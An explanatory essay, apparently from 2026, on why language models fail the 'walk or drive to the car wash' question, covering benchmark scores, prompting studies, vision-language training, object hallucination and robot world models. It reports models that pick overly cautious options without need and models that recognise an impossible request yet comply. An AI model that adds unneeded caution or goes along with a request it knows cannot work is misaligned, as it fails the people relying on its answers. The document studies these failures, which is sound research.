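In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon who wanted to get a car washed asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. This is bad advice rather than a false statement, but it wrongly implies that the car doesn't need to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The models' training data presumably included plenty of text about car washes, so the question became a popular test of whether models understand the physical world.

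### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Within days, Opper, whose software gives developers access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice. Eleven chose to drive on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Thirty-three were wrong every time.

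Most of the wrong answers recommended walking such a short distance because it is more efficient and saves fuel. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same reasoning but recommended walking every time.

Opper also had a polling company put the question to about 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Some people may have answered without reading carefully, but having a body evidently doesn't guarantee the right answer.

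### Is the question ambiguous?

The car wash question doesn't say where the car is. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it*, some people on social media blamed the wording for the failures. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, sees such questions as tests of whether a model can work out what the user wants. The user's intent is easy to work out here, because if the car were already at the car wash, driving there would take a second car.

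*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), by the independent researcher Heejin Jo, suggests that ambiguity explains only some of the failures. Given only the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 trials. When the prompt also said that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, the model correctly chose to drive in six of another 20 trials.

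### How the distance outweighs the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models lean towards each answer. They used seven models that anyone can download, which let them read the exact probability of each possible next word. After the question they added the word "Final:" and calculated

score = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

where *p*(walk) and *p*(drive) are the probabilities that the model answers "walk" or "drive". A positive score favours walking. These are natural logarithms, so a score of +2.2 means odds of e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, in favour of walking.

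With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and the highest score corresponds to odds of almost a million to 1 in favour of walking.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where the sensible answer depends on the distance. A model that treated the car as essential would score below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, all seven models' scores fell with distance in much the same way for both errands. The need for the car only lowered the car wash scores, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points depending on the model.

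A model can therefore take the car into account and still give the wrong answer. In a made-up example, a short distance adds 6 points in favour of walking, a longer one adds 1, and the need for the car subtracts 4.

| Errand | Effect of distance | Effect of needing the car | Score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 50 m away | +6 | 0 | +6 | 400 to 1 for walking |
| Car wash, 50 m away | +6 | −4 | +2 | 7 to 1 for walking |
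| Coffee, 2 km away | +1 | 0 | +1 | 3 to 1 for walking |
| Car wash, 2 km away | +1 | −4 | −3 | 20 to 1 for driving |

The measured scores for the model Qwen3.5-27B are similar. At 10 metres, it scored +6.1 for coffee and +2.4 for the car wash. The need for the car greatly reduced the odds of walking, from about 450 to 1 to about 11 to 1, but the model still favoured walking.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving at 100 metres, and it did so in all six phrasings. But the need for the car lowered its score by only 2.5 points, less than for four of the models that failed. It got the answer right because it had little preference for walking to begin with, scoring only +0.9 for getting coffee 10 metres away.

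Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. In the six models that failed, changing the distance had 1.2 to 38 times as much effect as changing the purpose of the trip. They treat this as a rough comparison because the result depended heavily on the replacement wording.

The scores measure the answer a model gives before it writes any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored very well here, was right only once in ten runs of Opper's test, so how people ask the question matters a great deal.

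### Prompts that change the answer

Jo found that a prompt could help a lot without adding any facts. Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to write out the situation, task, action and result, a framework called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. It then gave the correct answer, to drive, in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described it as getting the person there. Adding the details about the user and the car, along with some background about a road trip, raised the score to 20 out of 20.

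The same instructions can fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested them on a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching app, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

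Jo blames instructions in the app's prompt that encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the framework, and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed in many other ways. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so the model might have done well without it.

In both studies driving was always correct, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" more often would appear to fix the problem. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, one question involves a couch too heavy to carry and the other a lamp, so the sensible choice differs. All ten models they tested chose the more cautious option unnecessarily in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

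They then tried three prompts, each asking for one of step-by-step reasoning, a list of necessary conditions, or a breakdown of the goal. Across four models, only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by about four percentage points. These models already answered most of the questions with a hidden requirement correctly, so they had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5 had on the car wash question.

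### Impossible requests

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to focus on prominent but irrelevant details "salience bias". Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests are padded with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and not produce a plan that ignores it.

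Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models had pass rates below 30%. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers. The researchers kept requests that had made a model fail during development, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the requests and passed only 27% of them. The paper also reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but this figure leaves out the cases where it recognised the trap and refused.

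### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model might fail such questions because it doesn't understand the physical situation, as LeCun's view of language models would suggest, or because it has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If the knowledge is missing | If the model has it but doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that adds no facts | Should help little | Can help a lot |
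| A direct question about the missing step | Should often get a wrong answer | Should usually get a right answer |
| Longer reasoning | Should help little | Should help if it brings up the requirement |
| Newer models | Should improve mainly if training teaches them more about the physical world | Can improve through better training in reasoning |

The prompting results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, since writing out the task gave it no new information. After each of its 20 wrong answers to the plain question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This was a strong hint, but the model still had to know that the car wouldn't get there by itself. There is a similar gap between what models list freely about a word and how they rate it on request.

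Wu and colleagues also argue that models have the relevant knowledge. They asked four models directly about the facts behind requests the models had failed, and the models got more than 90% right. However, the test included only cases in which a model had mentioned the problem before complying, so high scores were to be expected. Cases in which the model never identified the problem would be a better test.

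Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a question had a hidden requirement. It was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, yet the strength of this signal was only weakly related to the model's answer. When the researchers copied in activity from a prompt that stated the requirement, Qwen3-14B's odds of answering correctly rose from about 4:1 to over 2,000:1, while GPT-OSS-20B's hardly changed. The evidence that a model has usable knowledge it doesn't use is therefore much stronger for Qwen3-14B, though even for that model the classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording.

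Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps. Chris Hay of IBM said that the models that failed the car wash question were typically small or had reasoning switched off. In Opper's test, Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, was right twice. Li, Krishnan and Padman let four models reason for between 256 and 16,384 tokens. Accuracy on questions with a hidden requirement stayed within five percentage points of the level without reasoning, which was already above 80%.

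Unused knowledge is the better explanation for the stronger models' failures, but having a body could still matter. Someone who imagines the trip to the car wash may notice the missing car without thinking about requirements, and years of moving things around could make that habit automatic. A model may know that the car has to be there, but only be able to state this when asked. If so, physical experience would help a model notice which facts matter, even if it taught the model no new ones.

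### How newer models do on fresh questions

Many models still fail the original question. Danilevsky told IBM that it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit, but in a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 wrongly chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. The models that now pass may have learned the answer in training, so new questions are a better test.

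In July 2026, Li and colleagues ran 100 pairs, including 16 in which something has to be at the destination, as the car does in the car wash question. They left out the car wash question itself because a version of it failed their checks with human raters. The raters judged several versions of each scenario, so they didn't necessarily find the original ambiguous.

| Model | Right when something had to be at the destination | Too cautious when there was no hidden requirement (all pairs) |
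|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 39% |

One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time. With other kinds of hidden requirement, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, they were right at least 92% of the time.

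DeepSeek R1 came out in 2025, before the car wash question spread, so it can't have learned from the publicity. It works only with text, yet it did far better than GPT-5.4, which accepts images. A model can evidently learn to handle most of these situations from text.

A model can do well on these pairs and still fail to reject impossible requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best of the ten at telling the paired versions apart, but it passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap. Choosing between two options may be easier than objecting to a request that has no good option.

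There seem to be no published results on fresh questions for the leading models of autumn 2026. Two models already had perfect scores on the destination questions in July, so their successors can probably handle such simple choices. Performance on impossible requests is harder to predict. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate on SaliTrap was about ten percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, but it still failed nearly half the test.

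## Does training on images and video fix the problem?

The text-only DeepSeek R1 beat GPT-5.4 on questions like the car wash one, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what training on images contributes. A fairer test compares a text-only model with a vision-language model built on it. In such comparisons, visual training brings small gains on some text questions and none on others. A model that accepts pictures can also make a new kind of error by describing things that aren't in them.

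### How a vision-language model works

In the most common design, developers start with a finished language model and add a vision encoder, a network that has already learned to turn small patches of a picture into vectors. A connecting network converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors, so the language model receives a picture and a question about it as one sequence. Developers train the combined system mainly on questions about pictures, which usually changes the language model's parameters too.

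The models before and after visual training form a matched pair because they share a design and the same original training. Both can answer questions that contain no picture. If the later model does better on these questions, the visual training is the likely reason. But visual training also adds text, such as captions, which could explain some of the improvement.

### Questions about the senses

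Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on two text-only tasks in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. The first used 349 groups of adjectives, such as "dry", "waterless" and "wet", and checked whether a model's vector for "dry" was closer to "waterless" than to "wet". Accuracy ranged from 50%, the same as guessing, to 72%. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest, and VisualBERT, its counterpart with visual training, scored 64%. Many models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened" because of the similar spelling, so the task is a poor test of knowledge about sugar.

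The second task had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as whether frying fish is usually louder than steaming it. People got 86.0% right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69.0%. Four matched pairs took this test.

| Text-only model | Its score | Score after visual training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 1.6 |
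| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | 63.9% | 1.6 |

The average gain was 2.3 points. Increasing the size of a text-only model helped much more. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 14.5 points higher than the 7B version. Qwen-Max, another text-only model, scored 68.7%, almost level with Claude.

Claude's whole deficit came from the visual questions, on which it scored 60% and people scored 85%. On questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92%, slightly above people's 88%, though it has none of these senses. Many of the visual questions require imagining something being rotated, folded or cut. For example, if someone cuts the numeral 3 in half horizontally, which way does the opening of the bottom half face? Claude answered "up", but the opening faces left. A model could know what a 3 looks like and still fail to work this out.

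Training on text alone can also raise scores. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions, its score on others rose from 58% to 79%. It may have learned the question writers' habits as well as knowledge of the senses. The same training didn't significantly help the Qwen2 models.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 69% figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether visual training helps a model picture something it has only read about. They gave models computer code that draws lines between listed coordinates and asked how many rectangles and trapeziums the lines would form. The lines were in random order, so the sides of one shape could be far apart in the code. The vision-language models did well when they were given the finished drawing, but with only the code they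 did about as badly as the text-only models they came from. This held for both pairs of models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral/Pixtral.

Singh and colleagues got better results by training a copy of a smaller Qwen model to reproduce, from the code alone, the original's internal activity when given the drawing. The copy usually counted better from code, even with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on drawings with no more than four. Visual training can therefore improve how a model handles text, but the usual training on questions about pictures didn't do so in this study.

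### Knowing that a dog is a mammal, and using it

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit from visual training. Models read a description of a scene, for example one with a dog on a surfboard, and answered questions such as whether it contained any mammals. A model got credit only if it answered correctly and also said "no" to four versions of the question about things that weren't in the scene. The vision-language model did better than its text-only counterpart in six of seven matched pairs.

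The gain came from how the models represented whole questions, rather than from more knowledge of categories. In one pair, the vision-language model separated the true category from false ones more clearly. When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and the vectors for words like "cat" and "animal" were arranged almost identically in both models of each pair. Pictures therefore seem able to narrow the gap between having knowledge and using it, which was so important for the car wash question.

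Part of the reason may be that the members of some categories look alike. The vision-language model did better on such categories, like horses and other equines, than expected from the text-only model's results. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why pictures help little with a category such as vertebrates, which includes both fish and birds.

Other experiments found larger gains on text. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), further training with images raised a model's score on a text-only retrieval task from 37.2% to 69.5%, on examples unlike those it had trained on. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) found that models got better at text-only scientific reasoning when they trained on images of document pages instead of their extracted text. But images of pages don't give a model any experience of physical events such as falling objects, and the benefit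 probably came from information that text extraction loses, such as the layout of a formula.

### Pictures and captions in small models

Very small models let researchers control everything that goes into training. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition inspired by how children learn, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on ordinary text with models trained on half text and half captions with their pictures. The test was whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Accuracy was 75.2% for the text-only models and 71.4% for those trained on the mix.

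The captions seem to have caused most of the drop. In a related design, a model trained on the same captions without their pictures scored 5.7 points below the text-only version. Adding the pictures raised the score by about 1.9 points, though with only three runs the true effect could be anywhere from −1.7 to 5.4. A drop after visual training, such as the one in the Qwen3 models' word ratings, may therefore have little to do with the pictures.

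Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, used images without captions. A language model normally starts with random vectors for its words. Bylinina instead gave "banana" a starting vector computed from pictures of bananas, did the same for other words that label parts of images, and then trained the model on text alone. Knowledge of objects' properties improved in all nine set-ups, by 1.3 points on average, while grammar didn't consistently change.

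In a second test, which asked models to prefer "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green", the model with visual starting vectors scored two to three points higher. The gain was largest for colour, which is also where text-only models differ most from people. However, words whose starting vectors came from pictures gained no more than equally common words whose vectors didn't, so it isn't clear how the pictures helped.

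### Removing one direction from a model's internal states

Test scores can't show whether a model uses anything it learned from pictures when it answers a text question. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by interfering with models' internal states.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector *h*, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the vectors for text, averaged those for images, and took the direction from one average to the other. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 in that direction. To remove it, they replaced each *h* with

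*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. With only two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 1), then *h* · *v* is 4 and *h*′ is (3, 0). The model loses whatever it stored along that direction and keeps the rest.

They tried this on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together, using two text-only tasks. In the navigation task, the model read a list of steps and turns and had to say whether they led back to the start. In the other, it evaluated logical expressions such as "not True and False". When they removed the direction at a single layer, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on navigation and rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. When they removed it from the first eight layers, navigation accuracy fell by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B but by only 2.0 in the text-only LLaMA-7B.

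The comparison with LLaMA is weaker than it looks, because Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch rather than building it from LLaMA-7B, which only has a similar design. A direction that matters in one network may have no role in another, and when Zhang and colleagues moved directions between unrelated models, they found no selective effect on spatial tasks. Qwen2.5-7B allows a better comparison because its vision-language version was built from it. Removing the direction from the text-only model hurt its performance on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on control tasks. The model had evidently learned much of this structure from text before it saw any pictures.

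Chameleon was also bad at the navigation task to begin with, scoring about 41% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Removing the direction lowered its score to about 14%, which is too low for guessing, so the model must have often chosen the wrong answer or given no usable one. The researchers acknowledge that changes in how a model tends to answer explain part of such shifts.

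Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. On questions about how a described scene looks from another position, removing the direction cut its accuracy from 59% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model still answered at least 94% of the time, and its recall of colours and materials from a description fell only from 100% to 96%. But in the 32B version, the same recall fell from 100% to 29%, so the direction isn't purely spatial in the larger model.

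These experiments show that vision-language models use internal states linked to vision when they reason about text, but not that this makes the models more accurate. A model could do worse without these states because it has come to depend on them, even if it would have been just as accurate had it never developed them. In one version of the experiment, removing the direction even raised Qwen3-VL-32B's navigation score by 39 points.

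### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model depends on visual structure, while Yang and colleagues measured how accurately it answers questions. A model can come to depend on visual structure without answering more questions correctly. Accuracy also varies with how the question is asked. Qin and colleagues found a gain when a model had to apply a category to a scene, but not when they asked about the category directly.

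The benefit of training on images also depends on the task. Pictures contain a lot of information about colour and which animals look alike, and models trained on them tend to do better on tests of such knowledge. Pictures contain little information about grammar. To work out a shape from coordinates, a model needs a procedure that it doesn't necessarily learn from answering questions about finished drawings.

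Visual training may also add less to a larger model, which has already learned more from text. In Yang and colleagues' four pairs of models, the weakest text-only model gained 3.4 points and the strongest gained 1.6. Four pairs from different developers can't establish a trend. None of these studies measured whether visual training makes a model state fewer falsehoods when it answers from memory.

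### Describing things that aren't there

If asked whether a photograph of a savannah contains an elephant, a vision-language model can say yes when there isn't one. Researchers call this object hallucination, and it can happen even if the vision encoder has processed the image correctly.

*NoLan* (2026) examined such errors in LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Comparing the encoder's vector for a picture with its vector for an object's name showed whether the object was present, even when LLaVA answered wrongly. When LLaVA was wrong, its answer probabilities were also closer to those it gave without the picture than when it was right. The language model's learned associations with savannahs had overridden what the encoder detected.

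Models trained on images can still answer from what they learned about familiar things, even when the picture contradicts it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a dog, then asked models to count. The models averaged about 17% correct and usually gave the normal number.

High scores on a visual test don't prove that a model made full use of the images either. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that accuracy can stay surprisingly stable when researchers weaken the visual evidence or remove the relevant part of the picture. If most kitchens have a sink, for example, a model can often correctly answer that a pictured kitchen has one without using the picture.

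Current models are better but still make such errors. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 sets of visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on counting, while people scored 94.0. The researchers also asked it to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley with the help of an image generator. The result looked convincing, but it showed five pins where there had been four, added pins to an empty lane, and changed the lane number. A similar error in a medical scan, such as an invented spot, could cause harm.

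### Space and video

The latest models are close to people on some spatial tasks but lag behind them on video. Video might seem more useful than still pictures for training models about the physical world, because people learn about it by watching it change.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
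| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 75.6 | 82.6 |

Each of these scores from Rasheed and colleagues combines several tests of one ability. Precise measurement is harder for models. When GPT-6 Astra reconstructed a scene in three dimensions from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised model. A robot may correctly detect a cup on the table and still misjudge where to close its hand.

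The gap between people and models is much larger on tests that require building up a picture of a whole place. *GST-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out from a video where objects are, where the camera is, and how the scene fits together. People scored 79.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 42.7% and GPT-5 40.9%. Models with extra training for robotics had the same weakness. Both leading models came out in 2025, so newer ones may have closed part of the gap.

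The more recent *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict spatial changes. People scored 87.2%, while the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. General-purpose models again did better than models trained specifically for spatial tasks, so training on more spatial examples won't necessarily fix the problem.

Results also vary widely between tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96.1% of 85 visual problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Without the pictures, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4%. Both models came out before GPT-6 Astra, but Fable 5 was already strong at reasoning and coding.

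All these tests measure what a model can do with a video or picture in front of it. They don't isolate what training on video adds. Conclusions about models that learn by predicting video, as some robot systems do, need separate evidence. Good vision seems to offer little protection against hallucinations about facts that no picture contains. GPT-6 Astra scored best on most of the abilities that Rasheed and colleagues tested, yet it still often guesses when it doesn't know a fact.

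## Do robots and learned simulators of the world hallucinate less?

Robots can act on a false belief even though they have cameras and can see at once when an action has failed. In 38% of runs in one simulated test, a robot arm failed to pick up an object and then moved towards the destination as if it were carrying it. There seems to be no published comparison of how often robots and chatbots state false facts, so most of the evidence concerns false beliefs about the surroundings.

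### Training on sensory data and feedback while acting

Contact with the world could help a system in two ways. Training on images, video or recordings of movement may teach it things that text leaves out. Feedback while it acts may expose a false belief before the next step. A system can have either benefit without the other.

| System | Trained on sensory data? | Gets feedback while acting? |
|---|---|---|
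| Text-only chatbot without tools | No | No |
| Text-only agent that runs commands | No | Yes, as text |
| Vision-language model answering one question about a photograph | Yes | No |
| Robot with a camera | Yes | Yes |

A software agent gets feedback without a body when it reads an error message. The toddler who reaches for a missing cup also gets feedback, but LeCun's comparison of a child's visual data with a chatbot's text is about training.

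### Plans for the wrong room

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as planners for household robots. Each model received a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated room, and had to state the goals that the robot's other software should achieve. Using 2,574 prompts, the researchers created mismatches between the task and the room in four ways: they mentioned an absent object in the instruction, removed a needed object from the room, renamed the room's objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole room with an unrelated one.

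For five of the models in the VirtualHome simulator, the table shows what share of the objects in their answers were not in the room.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
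| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report hallucination rates up to 40 times those for ordinary prompts, partly because the ordinary rates were so low. Most models did worst when the room was unrelated to the task and the right response was to make no plan. Calling an object by a different name is a milder problem. A model that writes "washing machine" instead of the listed "washer" still refers to an object in the room, although software that needs the exact name could fail.

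Some models included an object in their plans even after writing that it was missing. Two small reasoning models, for example, wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list but that the task implied one. Other plans contained only real objects and were still wrong. One model was asked to turn on a missing washing machine and turned on the shower. Another was told to stroke a cat, wrote that there was no cat, and set the goal of picking up some clothes instead.

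The study also allows a rough comparison between feedback and sensory input. When the instruction mentioned an absent object, three small text-only models included it in their answers 61–81% of the time. That fell to 46–65% after a general message that the answer didn't fit the room, and to 0–5% after a message that named the absent objects. In a separate test with three vision-language models, adding a picture to the written list lowered the rate by only five to nine percentage points, and the models did worse with only the picture than with only the list.

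The specific message practically contained the answer, so this isn't a fair comparison. Even with that message, the three text-only models included missing objects in 25–42% of cases in the unrelated room. The models only wrote goals, so we can't tell from the study whether a robot that searched the room for a washing machine would have given up.

### Robots that carry on after a missed grasp

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots.

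In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a robot acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't. They tested two models, OpenVLA (2024) and π0.5 (2025), on simulated tasks that involved moving objects, then retrained both to reduce the problem.

| Share of runs | OpenVLA, before → after | π0.5, before → after |
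|---|---|---|
| Closed the gripper without touching the object | 70% → 44% | 39% → 23% |
| Moved on towards the destination without the object | 38% → 20% | 8% → 4% |
| Opened the empty gripper at the destination | 16% → 6% | 2% → 0% |
| Completed the task | 26% → 58% | 42% → 54% |

Lee and colleagues count all three errors as hallucinations, which gives overall rates of 70% and 40% before retraining. But a robot that closes its gripper on air may only have misjudged a distance. Moving on without the object is better evidence of a false belief, and π0.5 rarely did that. The two models were also tested on different tasks, which may partly explain the gap between their rates.

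The robots' cameras kept sending images during these errors. In failed runs with hallucinations, the models gave less weight to the parts of the image that showed the gripper and the object. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that were most active in hallucinating runs, then retrained the robot models to suppress them and strengthen features typical of success.

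This retraining added no sensors, so at least some of the errors came from how the models used images they already had. The retraining cut the share of runs on a real robot arm that both hallucinated and failed by 22 percentage points, but that result comes from only 50 runs across the two models.

Some errors may be harder to remove. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) shows that common model designs can produce physically impossible movements because of their mathematical structure. Suppose a robot can reach around a vase on the left or the right, and its model produces a movement by smoothly transforming random numbers. If some numbers give the left path and others the right, some numbers in between must give a path through the vase, even if the robot has a better camera. Soh and Lim find related trade-offs in tasks that need great precision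 and in long plans.

Training for robotics can also make a model worse at recognising what an instruction refers to. *STAR* (2026) cites research finding that simply adapting a vision-language model to produce movements can erode the knowledge it uses to connect words with visual input.

### Predicting pictures or predicting features

A robot could predict the results of several actions and choose the best, instead of reacting to each image. For this it needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and a proposed action. Reka's *WorldModelGym* describes a cycle in which the agent compares the predicted consequences, carries out one action, observes what happened and updates its estimate of the state. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people do something similar, using a small-scale model of reality in their heads.

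A generative world model predicts the future as pictures or video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, can generate up to a minute of video from one or more images and fill in parts of a scene that the images don't show. These models have to draw every detail, including many that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

LeCun prefers a design called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the next image. An encoder *E* turns the image *x*ₜ into a vector of features, and a predictor *P* uses this vector and the action *a*ₜ to predict the vector for the following image. In its simplest form, training tries to reduce

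error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. If a robot knocks a cup off a table, the vector could record that the cup is falling without recording the exact pattern of light on its side.

If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the predictor can get an error of zero under this formula without learning anything. This problem, called collapse, helps explain why French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes such systems as "notoriously fragile". LeWorldModel, a small JEPA system that LeCun co-wrote, addresses collapse with a second term in the training formula that keeps the vectors spread out. French Tech Journal reports that LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, trains stably from raw pixels, and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pre-trained models.

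After a missed grasp, a JEPA model could still predict the vector that represents a held fruit, even though it doesn't generate images. This would be the same error as drawing a fruit in an empty gripper, but people would find it harder to notice than a mistake in a video.

### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) says the company aims to build systems that learn the rules of the physical world from live sensory data instead of text alone.

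The strongest public results for JEPA come from outside AMI. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. Researchers at Meta and at Mila, an institute in Montreal, contributed to LeWorldModel, so it isn't clearly an AMI result either. Tech Times said in a headline that other preprints from LeCun's circle support the approach, but that current models "stay brittle".

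AMI doesn't appear to have published a test of whether its systems hallucinate less. Pascale Fung of AMI argues that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models (雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, in Chinese). In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but hasn't announced product plans.

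### A missed grasp shown as a success

Generative world models are easier to test because researchers can compare their videos with recordings of real events. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026) called for benchmarks that test hallucination directly, and *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provided one.

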